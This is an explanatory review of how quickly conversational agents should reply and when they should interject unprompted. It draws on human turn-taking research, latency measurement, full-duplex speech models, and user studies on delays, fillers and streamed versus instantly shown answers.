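# Response speed and intervention timing in conversational agents

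## What do speed and timing mean for an agent in a conversation?

A conversational agent is a computer program that converses in ordinary language, by voice or in writing. Examples include voice assistants, automated telephone lines and the voice modes of chatbots, and researchers are also building agents that join conversations among several people. An agent's contributions have to be well timed as well as correct. Good timing requires two separate abilities: answering promptly when somebody addresses the agent, and choosing a good moment to speak when nobody has addressed it.

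Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are on a voice call planning a weekend away, with an agent listening in. The agent has found that hotels in the city centre cost half as much again on Friday as on Sunday. The fact is correct and the friends would want to have it. (Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should AI Chime In?*, use a similar case from typed group chat to separate the relevance of a message from its timing.)

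Suppose the agent speaks as soon as it has the prices. The friends are still arguing about which weekend suits everyone, nobody has mentioned hotels, and the interruption makes Ben lose his train of thought. If the agent waits ten minutes, until Chloe asks whether they should stay in the centre, the price difference helps them choose their nights. If it waits until Ana has paid for two non-refundable nights, the same information can only annoy them.

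Now Ana asks the agent directly what the hotel costs on Friday. If the agent starts answering 0.3 seconds after she stops speaking, the call continues much as it would with a fourth friend. If it starts the same correct answer after 3 seconds, Ana may wonder whether it heard her, ask again, and talk over the answer.

### Replying and intervening

A reply is an agent's answer to a turn addressed to it. An intervention is a contribution that nobody asked the agent for.

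The distinction predates voice agents. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson used tape recordings of natural talk to work out how speakers hand over to one another. Their rules apply at each point where the current speaker could be finished. If the speaker has picked someone, for instance by asking that person a question, only that person has the right to speak next, and they are obliged to do so. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start but no one has to, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If no one starts, the current speaker may go on, and the same rules apply at the next possible ending. In one of their transcripts, a woman called Sara offers something to Ben and then to Bill. Each man speaks because she picked him, while Sara takes both her turns without being picked.

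When an agent replies, it has already been chosen as the next speaker. Everyone in the conversation knows it is the agent's turn, but not how long they will have to wait. Timing is therefore mostly a matter of speed, although the agent must first establish that the person has finished. An agent that intervenes could always stay silent, so it needs a reason to speak at all and a reason to speak now rather than in a minute.

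An intervention needs to arrive within its acceptable window, the span of turns or seconds in which it is still welcome or useful. Low latency is neither sufficient nor necessary for this. Response latency is the time from the end of a person's turn to the start of the agent's reply, so it can't be measured for an intervention, which doesn't follow a turn addressed to the agent. If we measure from the moment the agent finds the useful fact instead, the agent that broke into the argument about dates was the fastest of the three, but its timing was still poor. The agent that waited ten minutes did well, and would have done just as well if it had needed twenty seconds to look up the prices, provided the friends were still discussing hotels.

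Sometimes an agent is more useful when it waits. *Jarvis* (2026) describes a spoken agent for groups that waits when a participant says something false, to see whether the others will correct it. The developers removed both the wait and the check for a correction, then replayed conversations in which the group had corrected the error two turns later. The faster agent spoke before the group's correction 80 percent of the time. Because these were replays, the result doesn't show how much the participants would have minded.

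Speed does matter once an agent has decided to speak. An open turn goes to whoever starts first, so if an agent needs two seconds to produce its first word, Ben will often already be talking. Some chances to speak are also very short. *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) points out that a warning has to come before the person does the dangerous thing.

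Their experiments show how much the two abilities can differ in existing systems. They wrote 40 monologues, varied a single sentence in each, and played them as synthetic speech to five families of speech models, counting how often a model began to speak within four seconds of that sentence. One model, PersonaPlex, began speaking after 34 percent of direct questions, 10 percent of neutral sentences, 16 percent of remarks about an imminent hazard and 7 percent of false claims. After a silence of 1.5 seconds, it began speaking 83 percent of the time. Most of these monologues had their pauses removed, which is a difficult condition for any listener. With natural pauses restored, PersonaPlex spoke far more often, but about equally often after neutral sentences, hazards and falsehoods, so having a good reason to speak up made little difference.

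### Turns, gaps and the floor

A turn is one speaker's talk until somebody else takes over, such as Ana's "How much is the hotel on Friday?" The floor is the right to speak, which speakers pass to one another. If Ana stops mid-sentence to remember the hotel's name, she still has the floor, and her silence is called a pause.

A gap is the silence between two speakers' turns. If Ben answers Ana's question half a second after she finishes, the gap is 0.5 seconds. If he starts 0.2 seconds before she finishes, their turns overlap and the gap is −0.2 seconds. Overlap is not a fault in itself. Sacks and colleagues found that it is common but brief in ordinary talk.

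A pause within a speaker's turn and a gap between turns sound the same while they last. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) notes that their typical lengths overlap, so a listener cannot tell from the length of a silence alone whether the speaker has finished their turn. This ambiguity causes much of the difficulty in building a voice agent.

*Talking Turns* (2025), a test of how speech models handle turn-taking, defines a backchannel as an utterance that acknowledges the speaker without taking the turn. Chloe's short "uh-huh" while Ben reads out train times is an example. Here too, the agent can't reliably tell from the sound alone what the listener means. If Chloe says "right" while the agent is talking, she may be encouraging it to continue, starting an objection, or answering someone in her kitchen. The agent should stop only if she is objecting.

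### Where response latency begins and ends

In the exchange shown here, Ana asks "How much is the hotel … on Friday?", pausing for 0.6 seconds in the middle, and the agent replies.

```
seconds  0         1         2         3         4         5
         |         |         |         |         |         |
Ana      ################......#############
agent                                               ##########


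<------>


response latency: 0.8 s

         #  speech        .  pause within Ana's turn
```

Response latency runs from 3.5 seconds, when Ana's turn ends, to 4.3 seconds, when the agent starts speaking. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) similarly describes its latency test as measuring how quickly the agent starts its reply after the user finishes a turn. Ana's first silence, at 1.6 seconds, does not affect this measurement. An agent that mistook that silence for the end of her turn and started talking at 2.0 seconds would have made a false cut-in, which means speaking while the user still intends to go on.

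Not every published latency is measured between these two points. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026), a survey of 136 works, warns that the delay after the actual end of a turn and the delay until the person can hear something are not interchangeable. A measurement that starts only when the software detects that Ana has finished leaves out the time detection took, and one that stops when the agent generates its first sound leaves out the time the sound takes to reach her phone over the network. Two products can therefore advertise the same latency and keep her waiting for quite different lengths of time.

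### Two ways to build a voice agent

A cascaded system uses speech recognition to turn the person's words into text, a language model to write an answer, and speech synthesis to read it aloud. Most deployed systems follow this design, according to *DuplexCascade* (2026). Developers can reuse strong existing components and improve each one separately, as *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) notes. They can also read the text that passes between the stages, which makes mistakes easier to trace. In *Voice Agents*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that the delays of the stages add up, an early recognition error carries through to the answer, and plain text loses the speaker's tone of voice and any overlapping speech. A conventional cascade also needs a separate mechanism for endpointing, which means deciding whether a person has finished a turn or is only pausing. Uberti and Malkani,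 OpenAI engineers who have worked with such a mechanism, explain in *Continuous voice interaction with GPT‑Live* that guessing too soon cuts the user off, guessing too late feels sluggish, and the language model cannot start work until the guess is made.

A full-duplex model is a speech model that listens and speaks continuously and at the same time, so starting, staying silent and stopping can all be part of how it generates speech, with no separate step beforehand. Moshi, a research model from 2024, processes the user's audio and its own as two parallel streams, and Xu and colleagues cite a theoretical latency of about 160 milliseconds for it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* explains that GPT‑Live, the full-duplex model added to ChatGPT in July 2026, chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause or interrupt. However, developers have a harder time seeing why a full-duplex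 model spoke when it did, because there is no intermediate decision for them to inspect.

A system can be both a cascade and full-duplex. *DuplexCascade* is a cascade that can listen while it speaks because it splits the conversation into very short chunks and the language model acts on each one. In 2018, Google had already demonstrated Duplex, a system of separate modules that telephoned a restaurant and a hair salon to make bookings. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) count it as an early full-duplex system in *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems*. They also found that many newer models could in principle overlap with a speaker in more ways than they do in practice, since their behaviour stays close to the patterns in their training data. The models that Peng and colleagues tested were also full-duplex and could speak at any instant, but they had not learned when somebody needed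 them to speak.

### Six timing errors

An agent can get a reply wrong in three ways and an intervention wrong in three more. The examples come from the friends' call.

| Error | Decision | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reply | Replying | The answer comes after too long a gap | Ana asks for the Friday price and hears nothing for 3 seconds |
| False cut-in | Replying | The agent starts while the person still intends to go on | Ana pauses after "the hotel" and the agent answers half a question |
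| Missed reply | Replying | The agent never answers a turn addressed to it | Ana asks the agent, which treats the question as meant for Ben |
| Premature intervention | Intervening | The contribution comes before its acceptable window opens | Hotel prices during the argument about dates |
| Late intervention | Intervening | The contribution comes after its acceptable window has closed | Hotel prices after Ana has paid |
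| Needless intervention | Intervening | The agent speaks up although no moment would have been right | The agent repeats a price that Chloe has just read out |

An agent that waits longer before answering interrupts fewer people who are only pausing, but it also replies later to everyone who has finished speaking. Voice agents can therefore rarely reduce interruptions without increasing delays, or the reverse, and a latency figure is hard to judge without the number of interruptions.

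Interventions involve a similar balance, but the consequences of speaking too early and too late differ. The friends may still remember a price they heard too early, but hearing it after the booking is no use to them. This seems to be a reason to speak early, but if an agent keeps interrupting with things nobody needs yet, the friends will soon mute it and miss its useful interventions too.

An agent that never mentions the prices has made the late error in its most extreme form. Negi and colleagues count failing to make a warranted intervention as a timing error. This error is easy to overlook because it leaves nothing to hear on the recording.

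Silence can also be the correct action, for more than one reason. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) divides what a full-duplex model may have to do into eight actions: wait, ignore, take the turn, backchannel, stop, hold the floor, recover after an interruption, and interrupt. The model says nothing when it waits or ignores, but the two actions should lead to different answers later. After waiting through Ana's pause, the model should use everything she said before and after it, whereas after ignoring her aside to someone at the door, it should leave that aside out. *DuplexAct* therefore scores the later answer as well as the silence. An agent that stays quiet during Ana's pause but then quotes her the Sunday price has avoided the false cut-in but has still failed to answer her question.

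## How quickly do people answer each other?

People usually begin to answer a question within half a second of its end, and often before it has ended. The exact timing depends on the language, the answer and how researchers measure it. This variation matters for voice agents because a single figure from this research, 200 milliseconds (ms), has become a common target.

### Yes-or-no questions in ten languages

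Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, tested anthropologists' reports that the timing of talk differs greatly between cultures. They measured the gap between yes-or-no questions and their responses in video recordings of natural conversation in ten languages, some spoken by many millions of people and some by small indigenous communities. The person being asked is in the same position as an agent that somebody has just addressed.

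*Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, a review by Horton and Singleton (2022), gives the mean gap between turns as 208 ms. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) lists the averages for individual languages, which are within about a quarter of a second of the overall mean.

| Language | Mean gap before the response (ms) |
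|---|---|
| Japanese | 7 |
| Tzeltal (Mexico) | 67 |
| Yélî Dnye (Papua New Guinea) | 71 |
| Dutch | 108 |
| Korean | 182 |
| English | 236 |
| Italian | 309 |
| Lao | 419 |
| ǂĀkhoe Haiǁom (Namibia) | 423 |
| Danish | 469 |

Many answers came faster than these averages. *Speaker-change offsets* (2013), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, gives the study's medians as 0 ms for English and Japanese and 300 ms for Danish and Lao. About half of the English answers had therefore started by the time the question ended, and a smaller number of slow ones raised the mean to 236 ms. The researchers also counted a nod, or an audible breath before speaking, as the start of a response, so on a telephone line the first word would have arrived somewhat later than the times in the table.

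The same factors made people respond faster in all ten languages. People responded sooner when they had an answer than when they didn't, and sooner when they confirmed what the questioner had suggested than when they denied it. Nods came sooner than spoken responses, and people also responded faster when the questioner was looking at them. Stivers and colleagues concluded that speakers of all ten languages share one system of turn-taking, with slightly different tempos. They suspect that people are so sensitive to these small differences that another culture's tempo can feel like a fundamentally different way of talking.

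### All changes of speaker

Yes-or-no questions make up only a small part of conversation. Levinson and Torreira reviewed a study that timed every change of speaker in Dutch, Swedish and English recordings. The most common gap was about 200 ms, but about 40 percent of the changes involved some overlap, 41 to 45 percent took longer than 200 ms, and 70 to 82 percent took less than 500 ms. In their own analysis of 38 hours of English telephone calls, 30 percent of the changes overlapped, usually for less than 300 ms.

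Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022), in *From text to talk*, extended the comparison to 24 languages and 674,223 changes of speaker. The mean gap was 59 ms, but the larger sample includes every kind of contribution, down to a listener's brief "mhm", so this doesn't mean that people answer questions faster than Stivers and colleagues found. Slight overlap with the previous turn occurred at the start of 46 percent of turns, so a machine that can't listen and talk at the same time can't match human timing in about half of all exchanges. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld add that developers need to calibrate an agent's timing for each language, or people may find it overeager in one and stilted in another.

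The average gap can vary as much with the method of measurement as with the language. Levinson and Torreira list averages from 236 to 480 ms for English, and averages of −78 and 108 ms for Dutch. An early study of sixteen telephone calls between American friends produced a mean gap of 345 or 456 ms, depending on the threshold at which the equipment registered speech. Japanese speakers averaged 7 ms on yes-or-no questions and 389 ms when arranging travel by telephone, but the second figure is a geometric mean, which can only include positive numbers and so leaves out every overlap. Researchers also disagree about what to count as a turn. *Predicting Turn-Taking Outcomes in Multi-Party Conversation* (2026) measures a gap only when the floor passes to another speaker, which excludes backchannels.

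Timing also varies between individuals. *"Dyadosyncrasy", Idiosyncrasy and Demographic Factors in Turn-Taking* (2025) notes that extroverts overlap with their partners more often than introverts do. People also adjust their gaps towards those of their partner.

The longest silences reported in this literature are from northern Australia. In *Expanded transition spaces*, Gardner and Mushin (2015) studied five conversations among elderly Aboriginal women who spoke Garrwa mixed with a local creole and English. The average gap across 62 questions and answers was 0.75 seconds, and about half of all the silences in the recordings lasted more than 0.9 seconds. The women still followed the turn-taking rules that Sacks and colleagues had described. A response usually came within 1.5 seconds when the speaker had picked somebody to go next, but several seconds could pass when she had picked nobody,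 and the women showed no sign that anything was wrong.

Gardner and Mushin are reluctant to attribute the women's long silences to culture. The women had grown up together and were passing the time on a porch or veranda. White Australian couples, recorded at home in the evening or on a long drive, left similar silences, including one of 4.3 seconds after a direct question. The study had too few speakers to separate culture from setting, but it shows that people who know each other well can leave long gaps without awkwardness.

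### How people answer faster than they can plan

A gap of 200 ms is shorter than the time it takes to prepare a word. When people name a picture in a laboratory, they need about 600 ms to start speaking. Levinson and Torreira cite an estimate that divides this time into 175 ms to choose the concept, 75 ms to find the word, 80 ms to retrieve its sounds, 125 ms to arrange them into syllables and 145 ms to prepare the mouth movements. People need about 1,500 ms to start a sentence describing a simple scene.

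People also cannot be waiting for silence before they choose a reply. Consonants such as *p* and *t* contain short silences, so a listener needs about 200 ms to be sure the speaker has stopped. Choosing between two answers that are already prepared takes another 350 ms. A listener who waited for silence would therefore start replying after roughly 550 ms, but most changes of speaker are faster than that.

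Levinson and Torreira therefore argue that listeners work out early what kind of turn they are hearing, for example a request or an invitation, and plan their response while the other person is still talking. They hold it back until they hear signs that the turn is about to end, such as a completed sentence or a lengthened last syllable. Experimenters have shown that listeners use these signs. They took a Dutch question that meant "So you're a student at Radboud University?" and replaced the word for "student" with a recording of the same word from the end of a shorter question. Listeners who had to press a button when they expected the question to end often pressed it at "student".

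Evidence for early planning comes from a quiz experiment that Meyer (2023) describes in *Timing in Conversation*. Some questions gave the decisive clue early ("Which character, also called 007, appears in the famous movies?") and others gave it only in the last word. People answered about 300 ms sooner when the clue came early, and recordings of their brain activity suggested that they had begun planning within half a second of hearing it. However, planning while listening was slow. Bögels and Levinson (2023), in *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences*, point out that the early clue gave people about 1,700 ms of extra planning time but sped up their answers by only 300 ms. Even with the early clue, they took about 640 ms to answer.

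Ordinary conversation is faster than the quiz partly because much of it needs less planning. Knudsen, Creemers and Meyer (2020), in *Forgotten Little Words*, classified the contributions in 20 Dutch conversations. Of these, 19 percent were backchannels and 15 percent were speakers continuing after a backchannel. Another 18 percent opened with a filler or a particle such as "yes" or "no", which is easy to produce and gives the speaker time to plan the rest. Some apparent quick turns are also software errors. In a German corpus that Meyer discusses, 24 percent of the segments that a program had labelled as turns were continuations of the same speaker's earlier turn, often because both people had been talking at once.

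These objections only partly resolve the puzzle. Bögels and Levinson reply that studies limited to answers, with turns carefully marked by hand, still find mostly gaps of around 200 ms. Short, easy words help people to be quick, but they can't account for all of the speed. In the Dutch conversations, the contributions left after Knudsen and colleagues set aside all the easy categories began on average 81 ms before the previous speaker had finished.

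### What a delay communicates

People usually answer promptly, so they draw conclusions when an answer doesn't come. Levinson and Torreira give the example of a telephone caller who asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday. After two seconds of silence, he answers his own question with "Probably not."

In recorded conversations, refusals, disagreements and other unwelcome responses tend to follow gaps of 700 ms or more. After a gap of more than 300 ms, an unqualified acceptance is less likely and a "yes, but" is more likely. In an experiment, listeners began to infer reluctance at gaps of about 600 ms. The gap that signals reluctance varies between cultures, as Dingemanse and Liesenfeld note, and among the Garrwa speakers a willing answer could take 1.4 seconds. A Danish speaker's ordinary pause might therefore sound like hesitation to someone from Japan.

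Smaller differences in response time affect how well people seem to be getting on. Templeton, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast response times signal social connection in conversation*, put 66 students into six groups of 11 and had the members of each group talk to one another in pairs for ten minutes at a time. Most had never met. After each of the 322 conversations, both students rated how much they had enjoyed it, then watched a video of it and moved a slider to show how connected they had felt at each moment.

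Conversations with shorter gaps felt more connected. When the average response time was one standard deviation shorter, connection was 0.28 standard deviations higher. The same pattern held from one half-minute to the next within a single conversation, but it was much weaker, at 0.03. People felt more connected to partners who answered them quickly, while their own speed made little difference. Some students were consistently fast, and their partners tended to enjoy talking to them more.

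Twenty-two of the students came back and talked to three close friends each. Friends rated nearly all of these conversations so highly that comparing one with another wasn't useful. Within the conversations, though, people again felt more connected at moments when responses were quicker.

This doesn't show that speed causes the feeling, because people who are getting on well may find each other easier to predict. The researchers therefore edited six short clips of the students' conversations, changing only the gaps. The gaps averaged 279 ms in the original clips, 56 ms in a version that cut them to a fifth, and 557 ms in a version that doubled them. Each of 450 online participants heard all six conversations, each in one randomly chosen version, and judged how connected the speakers felt and how much they were enjoying themselves. The fast versions scored highest on both questions. Doubling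 the gaps lowered the enjoyment ratings, but the drop in connection ratings was too small to distinguish from chance.

The edited clips are good evidence that listeners use timing as a clue, since the words and voices were identical. They don't show how the speakers would have felt about the altered gaps. The conversations were also polite first meetings between American undergraduates. Templeton and colleagues expect that a fast response might mean something different in an argument, where it can show that nobody is listening.

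### Is 200 milliseconds the right target for an agent?

The most common gap between speakers in several collections of recorded talk is 200 ms, but more than 40% of speaker changes take longer. An agent that took 400 ms to answer a question would be well within the ordinary range in English and slightly quicker than average in Danish.

People take longer to answer questions beginning with words like "what" or "why" than yes-or-no questions, and longer answers need more preparation. Much of what people ask an agent is of this slower kind. People also tend to take longer to give bad news than good news, so an agent that gave every reply after exactly 200 ms would not match human timing.

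People can respond in 200 ms because they plan their answer before the question is over, which many agents cannot do. An agent that waits to detect silence has used up most or all of that time before it can begin. If it aimed for 200 ms without predicting when the speaker would finish, it would interrupt people who were still talking.

For English, the evidence supports a range of response times better than a single target. Gaps of up to about half a second are unremarkable, and at around 600 or 700 ms people start to hear reluctance in one another. It is less certain that they hear it in a machine. Templeton and colleagues argue that a quick response is an honest signal of connection because people can't consciously control their timing at that speed. This argument doesn't apply to an agent's fast replies, because a developer can set the agent's response latency.

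## Do people rate an agent higher when it answers faster?

People who speak to an agent rate it lower when it takes several seconds to reply. Ratings are harder to predict when people type. In one experiment, participants found answers more thoughtful when the text took longer to start, and users of a French website voted against answers that appeared all at once.

### Spoken agents

In *How quickly should communication robots respond?*, Shiwa, Kanda and colleagues (2008) compared response delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds to develop a guideline for conversational robots. Users of other computer systems usually prefer the fastest response, but the researchers reported in a 2009 article of the same title that people's preference with the robot peaked at one second and levelled off at two.

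The peak at one second is thin evidence that a fast robot should wait before answering, because Shiwa and colleagues also concluded that people's impressions of the robot stayed the same for delays of up to one second. They advised designers only that a robot should react within two seconds, which is a long time compared with the quarter of a second that English speakers average before answering a yes-or-no question.

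Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, ran a similar test with agents that could talk about anything. In their study, 54 people in virtual-reality headsets spoke to nine characters, including a hotel receptionist and a shop manager, whose lines came from a language model. A character began its answer after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. While the person waited, it did nothing, displayed a loading icon with a sound, or struck a thinking pose and said something like "Hmm, let's see." Each person experienced all nine combinations of delay and waiting behavior. The researchers rotated these combinations among the characters so that a likeable character would not raise the ratings for one particular delay.

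When the characters did nothing during the wait, participants judged them slower at each increase in delay. Characters that took 6.5 seconds to respond also seemed less engaging, less competent and more awkward to talk to than those that took 1.5 seconds. They left a worse impression, and participants were less willing to interact with them again. None of these five ratings differed reliably between 1.5 and 4 seconds. With other factors set aside, delay accounted for about 42 percent of the variation in perceived speed, but only 2 to 13 percent in the other ratings.

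Maslych and colleagues conclude that delay also damages trust, but they did not ask about trust directly. Their closest item was whether the agent was "reliable, competent, and interactive", which combines three qualities. Their evidence on overall preference is stronger. At the end, each participant named a favourite and a least favourite character, without having been told that speed was under study. If delay had made no difference, about 18 of the 54 favourites would have come from each of the three delay levels. In fact, 31 of the favourites had answered after 1.5 seconds, and 33 of the least favourites had answered after 6.5 seconds.

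Neither experiment measured what an agent gains by answering in 0.3 seconds instead of 0.8. Maslych and colleagues' system could not answer in less than about 1.5 seconds, and the robot's delays varied in one-second steps. Participants in the virtual-reality study also pressed a button to mark when they were speaking, so the characters did not have to detect when someone had finished, and the ratings don't reflect any annoyance at being interrupted by mistake.

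The context of a reply also affects how natural its timing seems, according to work by Roddy and Harte cited in *TurnNat* (2026), which describes a method for scoring dialogue timing.

### Fillers

A filler is a sound, phrase or gesture that shows an answer is coming. An agent can use one, as people do, while it prepares its answer. In a second experiment, Shiwa and colleagues found that a filler made people's impression of a robot that was slow to respond less negative.

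The virtual-reality study suggests a narrower benefit. Characters that posed and said "Hmm" seemed quicker at delays of both 4 and 6.5 seconds, but their other ratings did not reliably improve. The speed question asked how soon the agent began "responding meaningfully", so that participants would not count the filler itself as a response. The loading icon and sound had no reliable effect on any rating. After watching a video comparing the options, 35 of the 54 participants still ranked the human-like filler first for future systems, and participants were more willing to use a slow agent if it had fillers.

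Because those fillers combined a gesture with a voice, the study can't show which of them helped. *Wait for It* (Arora, Lodha and Siddharth, 2026) tested them separately. In a virtual café, 18 people had to get facts from a character called Alex, who took about two seconds to answer. During the wait, Alex either made a gesture (tapping his fingers or looking around with folded arms), said one of 24 recorded fillers chosen at random, sat still, or had a loading spinner over his head. On a five-point scale of how alive he seemed, the gestures scored 4.2, while the spinner and the recorded fillers each scored 3.4. Participants also found the gestures less distracting than the spinner or the recorded fillers.

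Sitting still scored 3.7, and the difference between that and the gestures could be due to chance. The experiment gives good reason to choose a thinking gesture over a spinner or a random "hmm", but little reason to think any of them is better than doing nothing for two seconds. Arora and colleagues suspect that the spoken fillers did badly because they were unrelated to what the person had just said. One participant found the conversation "little jittery". The experiment did not test fillers that fit the conversation.

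In *Behavioral and Symbolic Fillers as Delay Mitigation for Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), participants were more often looking at the agent's face when its reply began if it had used behavioural fillers than if it had used symbols or no filler. The researchers take this as a sign that people saw the reply coming, but participants' ratings of how expected the reply was did not clearly differ.

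An agent on a telephone line has no hands or face, so it can use only spoken fillers, and the evidence for those is mixed. Maslych and colleagues cite one study in which simple fillers made a robot seem less intelligent and less likeable, and another in which listeners judged recorded conversations more appropriate when the system used fillers than when it stayed silent. Fillers can also make latency figures misleading. If response latency is measured up to the agent's first sound, an immediate "um" lowers it even though the person gets the answer no sooner.

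### Typed answers that start later

A wait is less awkward in text chat, where people are used to pauses between messages and the screen usually shows that something is happening. Maslych and colleagues list several studies in which users of text chatbots preferred a short delay to a long one or none, because a short delay seemed more realistic. The effect of a delay may also depend on users' experience with chatbots. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a 2022 laboratory experiment by Gnewuch, Morana, Adam and Maedche in which delaying a chatbot's responses had opposing effects on people's sense of its social presence and on their intention to use it, and these effects differed between novices and experienced users.

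Chatbots built on language models usually stream their answers, showing the text as the model produces it. The wait then has two parts. The first, called time to first token, runs from the request to the first token of the answer (a token is a word or part of a word). The second runs from the first token to the end of the answer.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, varied only the time to first token. They recruited 240 people online and gave each three tasks to complete with GPT-4o. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, while others did advice tasks, such as helping a coworker who struggled to concentrate at home. Answers began after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the person's group, and then always streamed at 25 tokens per second. The system created the delay by holding back finished text,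 so longer waits did not make the answers better.

People who waited 2 seconds for answers rated them less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the answers less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44), but the 20-second group's usefulness ratings did not differ reliably from either group's. Delay had no reliable effect on trust, clarity or the three other quality ratings, and it did not change how frustrated people felt or how many requests they made.

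Many participants did not notice the delay, especially in the 2-second groups. Of the 140 who did, 31 percent took it as a sign that the model was thinking or processing, and 45 percent said it made little or no difference. Another 14 percent suspected a technical problem, most often after the longest waits. Interpreting the delay as thinking had an effect of about a third of a point on the ratings. The experiment doesn't show that people would choose to wait, since each person experienced only one delay and could not compare it with another.

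If people take a wait as thinking time, what the agent displays during it should matter. In *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), people told a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. Two versions of the chatbot displayed a "thinking" message for five seconds before giving advice. One message was about giving emotional support, the other about relying on evidence and expertise. A third version displayed no message, and people described it as less warm and as making little effort. They found the emotional message caring and the expert message competent, so they were responding to the wording as well as the five-second wait.

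### Pauses that fit the conversation

All of these agents waited for a fixed time, whatever the person had said. Human listeners vary their pauses, and Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to copy this in *Hear You in Silence*. In ten videos of counselling sessions, they noted when the listener stayed silent and for how long. Listeners answered direct requests for advice immediately, waited two or three seconds after a vague remark before asking the person to say more, and sometimes stayed silent for up to 16 seconds after an outpouring of distress. The researchers then built a text chatbot that classified each message and paused accordingly.

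Fifty people discussed a career problem and a relationship problem, half of them with a chatbot that paused and half with one that replied as soon as it could. In both conversations, people found the pausing chatbot more human-like, smoother and more interactive. In the career conversation alone, they also rated it reliably higher as a listener (5.74 against 5.05 out of 7) and for affective trust, the sense that it cared about them (5.45 against 4.73). Trust in the chatbot's competence did not differ in either conversation. One participant compared the pauses to their own: "If I reply slowly, it also means I am thinking carefully". A minority found the slowness frustrating because they expected a machine to be fast.

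Jiang and colleagues suggest that deliberation matters more in conversations about careers because people want practical advice as well as sympathy. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. With 25 people in each group, a reliable effect in one conversation but not the other is weak evidence that the effect differs between them.

The chatbots differed in more than their pauses. The pausing one was also instructed to acknowledge feelings or suggest a deep breath, and it displayed messages such as "Assistant is reflecting quietly" while it was silent. The researchers used a computer to compare the meaning of the two chatbots' replies and found no reliable difference, but this method can easily miss a change in tone. Several of the questions were also explicitly about the chatbot's response pace.

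### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to isolate the effect of a delay because slow answers also tend to differ from fast ones in other ways. Long answers take longer to write, difficult questions call for long answers, and models that reason before replying are slower and more capable. Chen and colleagues found two situations in which the delivery of an answer varied for reasons mostly unrelated to its content.

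The first arose on compar:IA, a website run by the French Ministry of Culture. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer it side by side, and the visitor can vote for the better answer or declare a tie. To save money, the site began storing answers in March 2026. If a visitor asked a model something it had recently answered for someone else, the software chose at random whether the model would write a new answer, which the visitor watched being streamed, or the site would replay a stored one.

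The developers had built short pauses between pieces of text into the stored answers so that they would look streamed too, but a software fault cut the pauses short. The median stored answer was complete within 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh answer to the same questions, so visitors often saw one answer fill its half of the screen while the other was still being written.

Chance decided whether a visitor received a stored or a fresh answer, so the visitors who got each kind from the same model to the same question should have been similar on average. The answers were also nearly the same length. Yet replaying a stored answer lowered its chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points, counting only votes in which the visitor picked a winner.

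Fresh and stored answers to the same question could still differ in wording, so Chen and colleagues also looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when shown at once from storage. These texts won 57 percent of those votes when streamed and 29 percent when shown at once. The comparison is not fully randomized, because the stored version always came later, but it rules out the explanation that the stored answers were simply worse. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that delivery changed the votes.

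Visitors explained their choices as if the content were at fault. Although the wording was the same, they were 23 points less likely to call the instant version complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. The contrast with an answer still being written on the other side of the screen explains only part of the penalty, because when both answers were replays, each still received fewer thumbs-up than answers in an ordinary pair.

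There are at least two possible reasons why people prefer streaming. They may value an answer more when they can see the work going into it, which Buell and Norton called the labor illusion in 2011. In their experiments, users of a simulated travel website valued the service more when it showed the search in progress than when it delivered identical results at once. Or text may be easier to follow when it appears gradually, whereas people may skim a block that appears all at once. The votes fit both explanations. Chen and colleagues propose telling some readers that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If the preference for streaming then weakened, that would support the perceived effort explanation.

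The penalty is large, but it applies to a particular situation. Most visitors never voted, and the stored answers were to questions many people had asked in the same words, such as "What is the capital of France?" Visitors who received a stored answer were no less likely to ask another question.

### Slower answers and follow-up questions

The other natural experiment concerns answers that were all streamed, some more slowly than others. Chen and colleagues worked out how long each answer should have taken, given the model, the length of the text and the amount of reasoning, and compared that with how long it did take:

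slowness = ln (actual time ÷ expected time)

An answer that took as long as expected has a slowness of 0, and one that took twice as long has a slowness of about 0.7. The measure covers the time from the request to the last word, so it depends on both the time to first token and the pace of streaming.

The calculation might still have missed some effect of content on slowness, so the researchers repeated their analysis using only the slowness caused by congestion. For example, if a model answers everyone else more slowly than usual on Tuesday because the company that runs it is overloaded, a visitor who asks it something that day will probably wait longer too, for reasons unrelated to the question. Comparing that model with others on the same day also prevents a generally busy Tuesday from distorting the result.

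Voters showed no detectable preference for slower answers. The estimated effect of doubling the wait, based on congestion, ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This range rules out a large reward for seeming to think harder, but not a modest penalty for answering slowly.

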